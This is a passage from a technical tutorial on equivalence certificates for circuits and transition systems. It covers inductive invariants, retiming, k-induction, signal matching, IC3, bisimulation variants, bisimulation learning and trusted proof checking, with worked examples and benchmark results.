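- Output condition: whenever R is true, the two circuits have equal outputs. If the outputs also depend on the current input, as in a Mealy machine, they must be equal for every input.
- Transition condition: whenever R is true, it is still true after one step on any input.

These are the conditions for a relation certificate, with a formula in place of the list, so the earlier induction proof applies unchanged. The start and transition conditions make R an inductive invariant of the combined circuit, and the output condition ensures that R is strong enough to prove the claim. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (Yu, Froleyks and colleagues, 2022) calls the start condition initiation, the output condition consistency and the transition condition consecution.

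The checker can't go through the pairs one at a time, so it uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver. Given a formula about bits, a SAT solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. For the transition condition, the query is whether any register values and input make R true now and false after one step. If the solver proves that none do, the condition holds for every pair. The other two conditions need one similar query each.

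If the solver finds such values, the certificate is invalid, but the circuits may still be equivalent, as with surplus pairs in a list.

### One register in place of two

Retiming is a common way to optimise circuits by moving registers across gates, either to use fewer registers or to shorten the longest chain of gates a signal must pass through in one step. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, give a simple case in which two registers a and b feed an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Retiming can replace a and b with a single register c at the gate's output.

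Suppose that a and b store two input bits p and q, and that the original circuit outputs a ∧ b, where ∧ means "and". The simplified circuit computes p ∧ q first, stores the result in c and outputs c. All registers start at 0. The certificate is the equation c = a ∧ b, and it meets all three conditions:

- At the start, c and a ∧ b are both 0.
- The outputs are c and a ∧ b, so they are equal whenever the equation is true.
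- After a step, a is p, b is q and c is p ∧ q, so the equation is true again.

The equation is also a state map, sending the original system's state with a = b = 1 to c = 1 and the other three states to c = 0. For a circuit with 64 such pairs of registers, the map has 2¹²⁸ entries, but 64 equations describe it.

The start values can make a backward move impossible. In the forward direction, the start value of c is a ∧ b. But suppose a wire splits into two branches, each with a register, and the two registers have different start values. A single register before the split cannot replace them, because it would send the same start value down both branches.

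### A true equation that is not inductive

In another example from Seufert and Scholl, the original circuit has five registers, the simplified one has two, and all seven start at 0. The obvious equation is true in every reachable state but fails the transition condition.

| Circuit | Register | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | r₁, r₂, r₃ | the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| Original | u₁ | r₁ ∧ r₂ |
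| Original | u₂ | r₃ |
| Simplified | s₁ | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ |
| Simplified | s₂ | s₁ |

The original circuit outputs u₁ ∧ u₂, and the simplified circuit outputs s₂. Both outputs are 1 exactly when all three inputs were 1 two steps earlier, so the circuits are output-equivalent.

A solver will reject the obvious certificate, s₂ = u₁ ∧ u₂, which just states that the outputs are equal, because a step can make it false. For instance, if r₁, r₂ and r₃ are 1 and all other registers are 0, both sides of the equation are 0. After one step, u₁ and u₂ are both 1 but s₂ is still 0.

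The circuits never reach this combination, because s₁ and r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ r₃ always store the same information about the last inputs. The equation about the outputs doesn't include this fact, so we add it:

s₂ = u₁ ∧ u₂ and s₁ = r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ r₃

Together, the two equations are inductive. After a step, s₂ has the old value of s₁, and u₁ ∧ u₂ has the old value of r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ r₃. These old values are equal by the second equation, so the first equation still holds. The second equation also still holds, because both of its sides become x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃.

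The first equation alone allows 64 of the 128 pairs of states. Half of these are unreachable, and each unreachable pair breaks the equation at the next step. The second equation removes exactly those 32 pairs. A true statement about two circuits often needs further equations before it can serve as a certificate, and finding them is the difficult part.

### Looking back several steps

Another remedy is k-induction, which assumes the equation for k successive steps instead of one. It requires the equation to hold for the first k steps from the start, and to hold at the next step whenever it has held for k steps in a row.

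In the example, k = 2 is enough. After any step, even from an unreachable state, s₁ equals r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ r₃ because both come from the same inputs, so the outputs must agree one step later. The solver must handle two copies of the circuits' logic instead of one. Engineers call this copying unrolling.

A successful k-induction proof doesn't directly produce an inductive invariant. Yu and colleagues get one by building a larger "witness circuit", which contains the original circuit and stores its last k − 1 states and inputs. Extra bits record how much of this memory the run has filled. The condition about k successive steps then becomes an inductive condition on a single state of the witness circuit.

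The checker verifies the invariant with three solver queries. It uses three more to confirm that the witness circuit has the same start values and transitions as the original for the registers they share, and that the witness circuit's invariant implies the original claim. A final quick check rules out circular definitions of the start values.

In *Certifying Phase Abstraction*, Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2024) relax this format so that the witness circuit can leave out some of the original circuit's registers. This helps when a program has simplified the circuit before proving anything about it, for example by removing registers that can't affect the result. The certificate can then be smaller and still apply to the original circuit.

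For some equivalent circuits, no value of k works. Seufert and Scholl give an example with a loop of two unreachable states in which the outputs agree. The circuits could go around this loop any number of times before reaching a state where the outputs differ, so agreement for k steps never guarantees agreement at the next step. The usual solution is to require all states in the sequence to be different, but this makes the proof harder to certify.

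### Matching signals instead of states

In the examples, each equation links a register of the simplified circuit to a value computed from the original's registers. Van Eijk's 1998 paper *Sequential Equivalence Checking without State Space Traversal* gives a way to find such equations automatically. The method compares signals, the values on the circuits' wires. Two signals correspond if they are equal in every reachable state for every input.

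Van Eijk's method is a form of splitting. It first groups signals that are equal in the start state. In each round, it assumes that all signals in the same class are equal now and checks whether they must also be equal one step later. It splits any class whose signals could differ. When no more classes split, the remaining equalities form an inductive invariant.

The earlier splitting algorithms divided up states, and there may be 2ᵏ of them. Here the number of rounds is at most the number of signals plus one, and the number of signals grows only in proportion to circuit size.

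For the circuits with five and two registers, the relevant signals are the seven registers, the gate m = r₁ ∧ r₂ and the original's output o = u₁ ∧ u₂. All nine start at 0. The middle column of the table shows what happens to them.

| Round | Classes with more than one signal | The same with an extra wire w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all nine signals | all ten signals |
| 1 | {s₂, u₁, u₂, o} | {s₂, u₁, u₂, o}, {s₁, w} |
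| 2 | none | {s₂, o}, {s₁, w} |
| 3 | none | {s₂, o}, {s₁, w} |

In round 2, the method separates s₂ from o, although the two are always equal. To keep them together, it would need the equation s₁ = r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ r₃, but no wire in the original has that value. Van Eijk therefore adds wires that retiming could have produced. The original's output gate combines u₁ and u₂, so the new wire w applies the same operation to these registers' next values, giving m ∧ r₃. No gate or register uses w as an input, so adding it doesn't affect the circuit's behaviour. With w, the method finds both equations of the certificate.

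Van Eijk tested the method on standard benchmark circuits and versions of them optimised by retiming and logic rewriting. On average, 85% of the signals in the original circuit had a match in the optimised one before a final round of optimisation, and 54% did after it. The program verified most of the circuits, but two were too large for the data structure it used to represent formulas.

Van Eijk's method never accepts circuits that differ, but it can fail on equivalent circuits. In *Inductive Equivalence Checking under Retiming and Resynthesis*, Jiang and Hung proved that the method always succeeds if the optimiser used only retiming or only resynthesis, which rewrites the gates between registers without changing the functions they compute. The method can fail if the optimiser used both. They extended it to cover retiming followed by resynthesis and then more retiming.

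If the optimiser instead performs resynthesis, then retiming, then resynthesis again, the circuits may have no matching signals. They still have a valid certificate, but it can't consist only of equalities between existing signals.

### Guessing equations and proving them

Seufert and Scholl combine signal matching with a general method for finding invariants, so the search can continue when matching signals aren't enough. Their program first simulates the two circuits and groups signals that stayed equal throughout the simulation. These groups are guesses, since a longer simulation might show that some of the signals differ.

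The simulation also compares signals at different times. In the example above, the original's output o always has the value that s₁ had one step earlier. This suggests adding a wire that computes the next value of o, which is the wire w. The program adds extra wires only where the simulation suggests they would help.

It then passes the guesses to IC3, an algorithm that finds inductive invariants by excluding unreachable states. IC3 keeps a series of formulas, where the i-th formula is true for every state the circuit can reach within i steps, and possibly for others. When the solver finds a state that satisfies the i-th formula and could lead to unequal outputs, IC3 tries to prove that the circuit can't reach it within i steps. If it succeeds, it adds a condition that excludes the state, usually along with many similar ones. When two successive formulas become the same, that formula is an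 inductive invariant.

If IC3 has only the equation about the outputs in our example, it can exclude the combination where s₁ is 0 and all three r's are 1, and then the three combinations where s₁ is 1 and a particular r is 0. These four conditions are equivalent to the missing equation s₁ = r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ r₃.

In the combined method, IC3 first assumes all the guessed equations are true, which makes its task easier. If it finds a separating input under this assumption, the input is genuine, because the assumption only removes possible runs. If it finds an invariant instead, the program still has to prove the guesses. For each equation, the solver looks for a state that satisfies the invariant and all the guesses but breaks the equation at the next step.

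If there is such a state, the program tries to prove it unreachable and adds the resulting conditions to the invariant. If it finds a run that breaks the guessed equation, or if the attempt takes too long, it drops the equation and restarts IC3 with the conditions that are still usable. Dropping a true equation can slow the program down, but it can't lead to a wrong result. In the worst case, the program drops every guessed equation and continues as ordinary IC3, which can in principle settle any case.

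When every remaining guess passes, the invariant and those guesses form a single formula that meets the three conditions. An independent program, Certifaiger, can check this formula without a record of which guesses failed.

A second version of the program first retimes the circuits, moving all registers as far forward as possible, which makes the circuits more alike. The resulting certificate is about the modified circuits, so the program must translate it back. For instance, if retiming replaced registers a and b with c, the program replaces c in the certificate's formula with a ∧ b. Seufert and Scholl prove that the translated formula is a valid certificate for the original circuits, so the check doesn't depend on the retiming being correct.

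### Results on benchmark circuits

Seufert and Scholl tested their program on 21 benchmark circuits, which they optimised with ABC, a widely used tool for designing and verifying circuits. They allowed one hour per comparison. When retiming was the only optimisation, the second version of their program proved equivalence in all 21 comparisons. The general-purpose tool rIC3, which also produces certificates and won two recent hardware verification competitions, failed on at least 11 of them, although it ran 16 threads and their program ran one.

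The table compares the first version of their program with dprove, ABC's own equivalence checker, on harder tasks. Dprove doesn't produce certificates. In the second row, Seufert and Scholl added a chain of three registers to every input before optimising the circuits.

| Comparisons | Total | Proved with a certificate | Proved by dprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiming and resynthesis | 21 | 18 | 19 |
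| The same with longer input chains | 21 | 17 | 17 |
| Hard examples from past competitions | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Collection of equivalence problems from earlier research | 310 | 310 | 310 |

Producing certificates only slightly reduced the number of circuits proved, but it often made the proofs slower. One circuit took dprove 11 seconds and the certifying program 1,295 seconds, and another took dprove 19 seconds while the certifying program failed. The certifying program also proved some circuits that dprove did not. On the collection of 310, the certifying program needed at most 20 seconds per comparison, while rIC3 solved 302 within ten minutes each.

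The last two rows are better evidence for general use than the first two. Seufert and Scholl made the first two sets with known optimisation steps that tend to leave many matching signals. They didn't know how the circuits in the other sets had been transformed. Two of the competition examples seem, from their names, to be based on the two circuits that were too large for van Eijk's program. These two examples took 78 and 15 seconds.

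Certifaiger checked all but three certificates in less than ten seconds each. The slowest check took 449.5 seconds, compared with 3,175 seconds to find the proof. These results show that the certificates are practical to check, but the paper doesn't report their sizes.

### How hard finding and checking are

Checking a proposed invariant is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as proving that a formula about bits can never be true. A single set of values is enough to show that an invariant is wrong, but when it is right, there may be no short proof that the solver's search covered every case. SAT solvers can often handle formulas with millions of variables, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

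Deciding whether two circuits are equivalent, with no invariant given, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, even if it needs exponential time. Equivalence is in this class because a search that can guess each next input correctly needs to store only the current pair of states and a step count, not the pairs it has already visited. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that a program without such guesses needs at most about the square of the memory.

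The difference between these two problems shows that short certificates probably don't always exist. Suppose that every two equivalent circuits had a certificate formula whose length was at most some fixed polynomial in the size of the circuits. Then two circuits would be equivalent exactly when the following statement is true:

There is a short formula R such that, for all register values and inputs, R passes the three checks.

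A program can evaluate the checks quickly for given values. Problems of the form "there is a short object such that for all short objects a quick test succeeds" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Circuit equivalence would therefore be at that level, and so would every other problem in PSPACE, because circuit equivalence is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE also contains the second level, so the two classes would be equal.

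Most complexity theorists believe that they are not equal, although nobody has proved it. If the theorists are right, there are equivalent circuits for which every inductive invariant is longer than any fixed polynomial allows. Adding registers, as in a witness circuit, doesn't avoid this problem. Checking a witness circuit also takes only solver queries and a quick test, so the same argument would apply if witness circuits were always short.

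Both circuits here have short descriptions, unlike the incompressible behaviours in the previous section, but the proof that they are equivalent may be long.

The problem is harder still when a large system is described as small parts that run in parallel and communicate, and an observer can't see some of the actions. Sawa (2005), in *Complexity and Decidability of Some Equivalence-Checking Problems*, showed that deciding equivalence for such systems is EXPTIME-hard, so every correct algorithm takes exponential time on some of them. This result covers bisimulation and many weaker notions of equivalence. If all actions are visible, deciding whether two systems allow the same sequences of actions is only PSPACE-complete.

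### A difference after 2ᵏ steps

A small circuit can also run for a very long time before a difference appears in its output. For example, a circuit can have a k-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 1 at every step, whatever the input, and an extra register, the flag, that also starts at 0. When the counter's bits are all 1, the next step returns the counter to 0 and sets the flag to 1, where it stays. The circuit outputs "yes" if the flag is 1 and "no" otherwise.

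This circuit and a one-state system that always outputs "no" give the same outputs for the first 2ᵏ − 1 steps and differ after step 2ᵏ. For k = 64, a computer simulating a billion steps per second would need about 585 years to reach the difference. The circuit has only 65 registers, but that gives it m = 2⁶⁵ states, so the bound of m + n − 2 symbols for a separating input is of little help.

A separating input is therefore not always a practical certificate that two large systems differ. In this case, a short argument can replace the simulation, because a counter that adds 1 at each step must eventually reach every value. But some differences have no short proof, unless PSPACE equals NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly.

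A long run can still have a short certificate. Suppose the counter adds 2 at each step instead of 1, and sets the flag when the count is odd. For k = 64, it goes through 2⁶³ different counts before it repeats, but it never sets the flag. The formula "the last bit is 0 and the flag is 0" proves that it always outputs "no", because adding 2 doesn't change the last bit. The solver can check this in one step, without following the run.

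### Computing the smallest system with formulas

So far we have assumed that someone has proposed the simplified circuit. If no one has, we can try to run the splitting algorithm on formulas that each describe a whole set of states. Many tools store these sets as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that evaluate a formula by testing one bit at a time and that share repeated parts. A small diagram can represent an enormous set if the set has enough structure.

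The classes can be difficult to represent because they may have much less structure than the circuit. A diagram for the relation between equivalent states must cover two copies of every register and often becomes too large. Storing each class separately avoids this, but there can be up to 2ᵏ classes.

Experiments from around the year 2000 compared three symbolic minimisation algorithms with a direct search of the original system for states that violate a required property. Minimisation usually took at least as much time and memory as the direct search. One reason is that, to find out whether a circuit can ever output "error", a program only has to find the states from which an error is possible. Minimisation also separates these states by when the error can occur, as splitting did on the long chain earlier.

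The quotient is more useful when the analysis that follows takes a lot of computation, or when someone will use the quotient many times. In probabilistic systems, for example, computing the probability of an event can take far longer than checking whether it is possible. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a tool that combines decision diagrams with minimisation, including for systems that have both probabilities and nondeterministic choices. Even for probabilistic systems, other experiments found that minimisation greatly reduced the number of states but usually did not reduce the total time.

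Later programs have made symbolic minimisation faster. On published benchmarks, a program with specialised operations on decision diagrams was up to 95 times as fast as earlier methods on a single processor core, and running it on 48 cores sped it up by a further factor of up to 17. The worst case is still exponential. As with merging for listed systems, it is usually better to compare a proposed circuit with the original directly, by looking for an invariant that relates the two.

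## Systems that make choices or take different numbers of steps

The certificates so far assume that each state has one next state for each input and that the two systems take the same number of steps. Many real systems don't meet these assumptions. A program with several threads can continue in more than one way, a protocol may make random choices, and a compiled program may need ten instructions for one step of its specification. Each case has its own version of bisimulation, which needs to be loose enough to accept good replacements but strict enough to reject those that lack a property someone needs.

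### Several possible next states

In a nondeterministic system, a state can have several next states on the same input. Two related states s and t must still have equal outputs, but the transition condition now has two parts, which apply to every input symbol a:

- If s can move to s′ on a, then t can move on a to some t′ that is related to s′.
- If t can move to t′ on a, then s can move on a to some s′ that is related to t′.

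For a partition, this means that all states in a class can move to the same set of classes on each input.

The standard example is a pair of vending machines. *Concurrency Theory* (Noll and Thiemann, 2025) describes them by their actions. The table gives a version with outputs on the states and a single input symbol, "step".

| Machine | State | Output | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then choose | R (start) | ready | P |
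| Pay, then choose | P | paid | C, T |
| Pay, then choose | C | coffee | R |
| Pay, then choose | T | tea | R |
| Choose, then pay | R′ (start) | ready | P₁, P₂ |
| Choose, then pay | P₁ | paid | C′ |
| Choose, then pay | P₂ | paid | T′ |
| Choose, then pay | C′ | coffee | R′ |
| Choose, then pay | T′ | tea | R′ |

Both machines can produce the same output sequences: "ready", "paid", then "coffee" or "tea", and so on. But no bisimulation relates R to R′. If the second machine moves to P₁, the first can only move to P, so P and P₁ would have to be related. They can't be, because P can move to a state that outputs "tea" and P₁ can't. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (Girlando and Montesi, 2026) proves in Lean that Milner's original versions of the two machines are not bisimilar.

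A statement about what remains possible can distinguish these machines, although no input sequence can. The statement "the machine can reach a paid state from which tea can't come next" is true of the second machine and false of the first. The Hennessy–Milner theorem guarantees that such a statement exists, in place of a separating input, whenever two states with finitely many next states are not bisimilar. Girlando and Montesi's Lean library includes this theorem.

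Whether the difference matters depends on the system's environment. *A short introduction to process theory* (2016) compares two devices that take in data and deliver each item at one of two ports. One device chooses the port when it takes in the item, and the other chooses afterwards. If a port can become blocked, the first device may get stuck with an item that the second could still deliver at the other port.

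A single relation must also work in both directions, as Park required. Suppose one machine always goes from "ready" to "paid" to "coffee" and stops. A second machine can do the same, but from "ready" it can also enter a jammed state that outputs "paid" and has no next state. Each machine can match every move of the other if we use a different relation for each direction, because the jammed state makes no moves that need matching. But no bisimulation relates the two "ready" states, because the first machine's "paid" state can move to "coffee" and the jammed state can't.

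### Tracking sets of states

A bisimulation still proves that two systems have the same output sequences, because each step of a run in one system has a matching step in the other. The converse is false: the two vending machines have the same output sequences, but no bisimulation relates them. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof of both facts.

The quotient may therefore be larger than necessary. No two of the five states in the choose-then-pay machine are bisimilar, so its quotient also has five states, although the other machine produces the same sequences with four. Nicol and Frohme (2025) note in *Deconstructing Subset Construction* that the quotient is the smallest equivalent system for deterministic automata, but not in general for nondeterministic ones.

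If only the output sequences matter, we can make both systems deterministic by tracking sets of states, as we did for nondeterministic automata. Here the next set depends on the output as well as the input. After "ready, paid", the first machine must be in {P} and the second in {P₁, P₂}. An ordinary relation between the sets can then certify the claim:

({R}, {R′}), ({P}, {P₁, P₂}), ({C}, {C′}), ({T}, {T′}), (∅, ∅)

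The last pair covers outputs that neither machine can give next. The checker confirms that the two sets in each pair are either both empty or both non-empty, and that every possible output leads to a pair on the list.

However, the number of sets can grow exponentially, and it is hard to predict whether it will. *A Close Analysis of the Subset Construction* (Baburin and Cotterell, 2024) proves that it is PSPACE-hard even to estimate the size of the smallest equivalent deterministic automaton to within a polynomial. The proof converts any automaton with n states into another with 2(n + 1) states. If the original automaton accepts every sequence, the smallest deterministic equivalent of the new one has three states. Otherwise, it has at least 2ⁿ. Such an estimate would therefore determine whether the original automaton accepts every sequence, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

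Many of the sets may also be equivalent. Nicol and Frohme cite real cases in which the full system of sets was 30, 2,500 and 5 million times as large as its minimal version. Their program merges equivalent sets while generating new ones, which avoids some of this work. The up-to-congruence shortcuts described earlier can also help when the task is only to compare two systems.

Computing the largest bisimulation takes little more than linear time in the number of transitions, so it makes sense to try that first. If it relates the start states, the systems have the same output sequences. If it doesn't, they still might, and tracking sets of states can determine whether they do.

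### Random choices

In a probabilistic system, the current state and input determine the probability of each possible next state. *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Systems* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2020) defines a probabilistic bisimulation as a division of the states into classes such that, on each input, all states in a class have the same total probability of moving into any given class. If the states have outputs, all states in a class must also have the same output. As before, we can compare two systems by placing them side by side.

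Take a modulo-6 counter that adds a random number at each step and outputs "yes" in states 0 and 3. In states 0, 1 and 2 it adds 1 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/6 and 2 with probability 1/3. In states 3, 4 and 5 it adds each of these numbers with probability 1/3. We check the usual classes {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}:

| From state | Into {0, 3} | Into {1, 4} | Into {2, 5} |
|---|---|---|---|
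| 0 | 0 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

States 0 and 3 move to state 1 with different probabilities, 1/2 and 1/3, but they have the same total probability of moving to each class. The quotient is a three-state counter that adds 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. Every output sequence has the same probability in both systems. For example, starting from 0, the output after two steps is "yes" with probability 2/3 · 1/3 + 1/3 · 2/3 = 4/9.

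As before, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If both vending machines choose between coffee and tea by tossing a fair coin, each output sequence has the same probability in both machines, but they are still not bisimilar. The condition also requires exact equality, so changing one probability by one in a million can break it. A later section covers inexact matches, which matter for weighted automata built from language models.

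Hong and colleagues use probabilistic bisimulation to prove anonymity. In the dining cryptographers protocol, a group finds out whether one of its members paid for dinner, without learning who. The payer stays anonymous if the system behaves the same way to an observer whichever member paid. Earlier automatic tools could prove this only for a fixed number of participants. Hong and colleagues write the states as strings of any length and the bisimulation relation as an automaton that reads two such strings together, so one finite certificate covers every group size. Their program found and checked certificates for two versions of the protocol in 6 and 28 seconds.

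*Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (2025) describes how L* can learn such an automaton. To answer a membership query about two strings, the program computes the largest bisimulation for the finite system with strings of that length. For an equivalence query, it checks whether the proposed automaton describes a bisimulation that relates the required states.

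### Different numbers of steps

An ordinary bisimulation needs n classes for the long chain described earlier, because each state takes a different number of steps to reach state n, the only one with a different output. If only the order of the outputs matters, the two classes {1, …, n − 1} and {n} are enough.

A system stutters when it changes state without changing its output. Stutter-insensitive bisimulation allows related states to stutter for different numbers of steps. In a deterministic system without inputs, it groups states into classes that meet two conditions. All states in a class have the same output. If any state in a class moves directly to another class, every state in the first class must reach that other class after finitely many steps, without entering a third class on the way.

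This condition is about whole runs, so a checker can't confirm it by looking at single steps. A ranking function solves this problem by giving each state in the class a natural number. Each state must move either directly to the next class or to a state in its own class with a smaller number. A natural number can't decrease forever, so every run eventually leaves the class. In the chain, the ranking function n − i works for state i. If we add a state that has the same output as state 1 but always moves to itself, it can't join the first class, because its number would have to be smaller than itself. Without the ranking function, a checker might accept a replacement that reaches the final output when the original waits forever.

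The quotient preserves every statement about a run that uses only "eventually", "always" and "until", such as "the output is 'no' until it becomes 'yes'". These statements make up linear temporal logic without the "next" operator. It does not preserve statements about the next step or the number of steps, such as "the output changes within ten steps". The two systems are therefore not output-equivalent in the sense used so far, and this kind of certificate is unsuitable for a controller with deadlines.

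### Bisimulation Learning

A few inequalities may describe the classes of a system with infinitely many states, even when nobody can list them. Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer (2024), in *Bisimulation Learning*, search for such descriptions automatically. One of their examples is a program based on Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. It starts with two integers x and y and, as long as they differ, subtracts the smaller from the larger. The question is which inputs make it stop.

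Three classes answer this question:

| Class | States | Next class | Ranking function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | x = y | Finished | none needed |
| Will finish | x ≠ y, both at least 1 | Finished | x + y |
| Never finishes | x ≠ y, at least one of them 0 or less | Never finishes | none needed |

If the two numbers are positive and unequal, subtracting the smaller from the larger leaves both positive and reduces their sum. From (6, 4), for example, the program moves to (2, 4) and then stops at (2, 2), and the sum falls from 10 to 6 to 4. If the numbers are unequal and the smaller is 0 or less, subtracting it doesn't reduce the larger, so the smaller never changes and the two never become equal.

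The search uses a decision tree, which assigns each state to a class by a series of yes-or-no questions. The first questions separate states with different outputs, here "finished" and "not finished". Later questions compare a weighted sum of the variables with a threshold. A program called the learner chooses the weights, the thresholds, the class that follows each class, and the ranking functions so that the conditions hold on a small sample of states.

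A second program, the verifier, then searches all states for one that violates the conditions. Both programs use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which extends SAT solving from bits to integers and other kinds of data. For example, if the learner puts all unfinished states of Euclid's program into one class with the ranking function x + y, the verifier could return the state (5, 0), which never changes. The learner adds this state to its sample and tries again. If no choice of numbers fits the sample, the learner adds another layer of questions to the tree. Once the verifier proves that no state violates the conditions, the tree, the next classes and the ranking functions form a certificate for all the infinitely many states.

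Abate and colleagues tested the method on protocols that synchronise the clocks of several devices. They compared it with the verification tool nuXmv, which they ran with either IC3 or binary decision diagrams. The table covers one protocol and two properties. Safety means that the clocks always stay close together, and agreement means that they agree exactly again and again. The time limit was 500 seconds.

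| States | IC3, safety / agreement | Decision diagrams, safety / agreement | Bisimulation Learning, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.1 s / 0.7 s | 0.1 s / 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 2,500 | 13.3 s / 423 s | 0.3 s / 0.3 s | 0.7 s |
| 2.5 million | timeout / timeout | 1.8 s / 31 s | 1.2 s |
| 250 million | timeout / timeout | 193 s / timeout | 1.6 s |

The larger versions divide each second into more steps, which mostly adds stuttering, so a small quotient still works. This makes such systems particularly well suited to the method. On 12 programs with unbounded integers, including Euclid's algorithm, average times ranged from 0.2 to 4.2 seconds, similar to those of specialised termination checkers. The quotient also shows exactly which inputs make a program stop, while those checkers report only whether it stops on every input.

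The search always ends for finite systems but not for all infinite ones. Abate and colleagues give the example of a countdown from any natural number to zero, with the outputs "even", "odd" and "zero". Each starting number produces a different number of changes between "even" and "odd", so no two states can share a class. The learner therefore enlarges its tree forever.

### Learning with several next states

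Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Bisimulation Learning*, extend the method to nondeterministic systems with a fixed limit on the number of next states. A ranking function for single states is no longer enough, because a state may have one move that leaves its class and another that stays. The new ranking function r gives a number to each pair of states. If s and t share a class and s can move to s′, at least one of these conditions must hold:

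- t can move directly to a state in the class of s′.
- s′ is in the same class as s, and r(s′, s′) is smaller than r(s, s).
- t can move to some t′ in its own class, and r(s′, t′) is smaller than r(s′, t).

The second case lets s stutter while t waits, and the third lets t stutter until it can match the move to s′. In both cases the delay can't go on forever because the number keeps falling. Because the number of next states is limited, the solver can check "t can move to some t′" as a finite list of alternatives.

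In one example, a program repeatedly subtracts one of two integers, x and y, from the other, sometimes choosing which, and stops when x is 0 or less. The learner found that the single condition 2x − y ≤ 0 divides the running states into two valid classes. From every state in one of them, the program can either stop or run forever, depending on its choices. This kind of quotient preserves statements about possible futures and about single runs, as long as they don't use "next", so it would distinguish the two vending machines.

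T2 was the only other tool that could check such statements for infinite nondeterministic systems. It ran out of time on 17 of the 93 statements tested across 22 programs. The new method failed to find a quotient for one program, for which T2 settled all four statements. For each of the other programs, the new method took at most 1.3 seconds on average. Specialised tools were often faster for statements about single runs.

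These examples need few classes. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) applies the same loop to systems whose states vary continuously, such as moving vehicles, and allows small differences between related states. According to the paper, useful quotients of such systems typically need many classes, which makes an SMT-based learner too slow. A faster learner can use any heuristic, because the verifier still checks every state.

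## What must be trusted when a certificate is accepted

When a checker accepts the six pairs for the modulo-6 counter and the three-state counter, nobody has to trust the program that found them. But the conclusion that two real devices always give the same outputs still depends on four assumptions:

- The soundness theorem is true, so a relation that meets the checker's conditions does prove output-equivalence.
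- The checker tests those conditions correctly.
- The tables or circuits that the checker reads describe the systems in use.
- The inputs in those descriptions include every input that can occur.

A mathematical proof can show that the theorem is true and the checker is correct. Whether the description and the inputs can be trusted also depends on facts about the devices and their surroundings.

### The soundness theorem

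The induction proof for the three basic conditions is short enough to check by hand. Checkers for larger systems use more complicated conditions, and these can be wrong even when they seem plausible, as with the rule that let a certificate omit a pair whenever all its next pairs were listed. Researchers therefore often write the proofs for these conditions in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean that uses a small core, called the kernel, to check every logical step.

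*Deciding Regular Expression Equivalence*, an Isabelle file from Isabelle_DOF, contains a proof of the theorem for regular expressions, that two expressions describe the same language if a bisimulation relates them. Each expression is a state. It outputs "yes" if it matches the empty sequence, and on input *a* it moves to its derivative, an expression for everything that can follow an initial *a*.

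For example, let 1 be the expression that matches only the empty sequence. Then 1 + aa\* and a\* describe the same language, and two pairs prove it: (1 + aa\*, a\*) and (a\*, a\*). Both expressions output "yes", and both have the derivative a\*.

Bonchi and Pous wrote Coq proofs for most of the results behind their up-to-congruence method, leaving out only the concrete examples. The proofs cover the procedure that enlarges two sets to test whether a pair follows from the list. The program they used in their experiments is separate, so the proofs show that the method is correct but not that the program implements it correctly.

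### The checker

The checker for listed systems is only a few lines long, so a careful reader can inspect it. Proving the program correct is a stronger option. The Isabelle file includes an executable function that runs Rot's search for a bisimulation on two expressions. If the function returns "true", Isabelle's proof guarantees that the collected pairs form a bisimulation and that the two languages are equal.

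The file ends by testing the function on the regular expressions 1 + aa\* and a\*. Isabelle runs this test as compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel verify each step. Accepting the result therefore also requires trusting the compiler and Isabelle's translation of the function into code.

### One checker for several kinds of certificate

Verification tools produce many kinds of evidence, such as paths, invariants, sets of pairs and logical formulas. If each kind needs its own trusted checker, every new kind adds code that must be trusted. *A framework for proof certificates in finite state exploration* (Heath and Miller, 2015) presents a single small checker for all of them.

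The checker tries to build a formal proof of the claim from a fixed set of inference rules. Such proofs are long and unfamiliar to most people who write verification tools, so the tool supplies only its usual evidence as the certificate. Short definitions, which Heath and Miller call clerks and experts, interpret this evidence for the checker. When the proof requires a choice, such as which next state matches a move, an expert gets the answer from the certificate. When no choice is needed, a clerk tracks the proof's progress.

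A certificate that two states are bisimilar is a set of pairs of states. Under one inference rule, the checker accepts the set if it can prove that the set is a bisimulation and contains the two states as a pair.

To prove that two states are not bisimilar, the certificate is a formula that is true of only one of them. For the two vending machines, with actions written on the transitions, it can be

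⟨pay⟩¬⟨tea⟩true

Here ⟨pay⟩F means that paying can lead to a state where F is true, and ¬ means "not". The formula expresses the earlier statement that paying can lead to a state from which tea can't come next, which is true only of the machine that chooses before payment. The experts use the formula to pick the moves that the other machine can't match.

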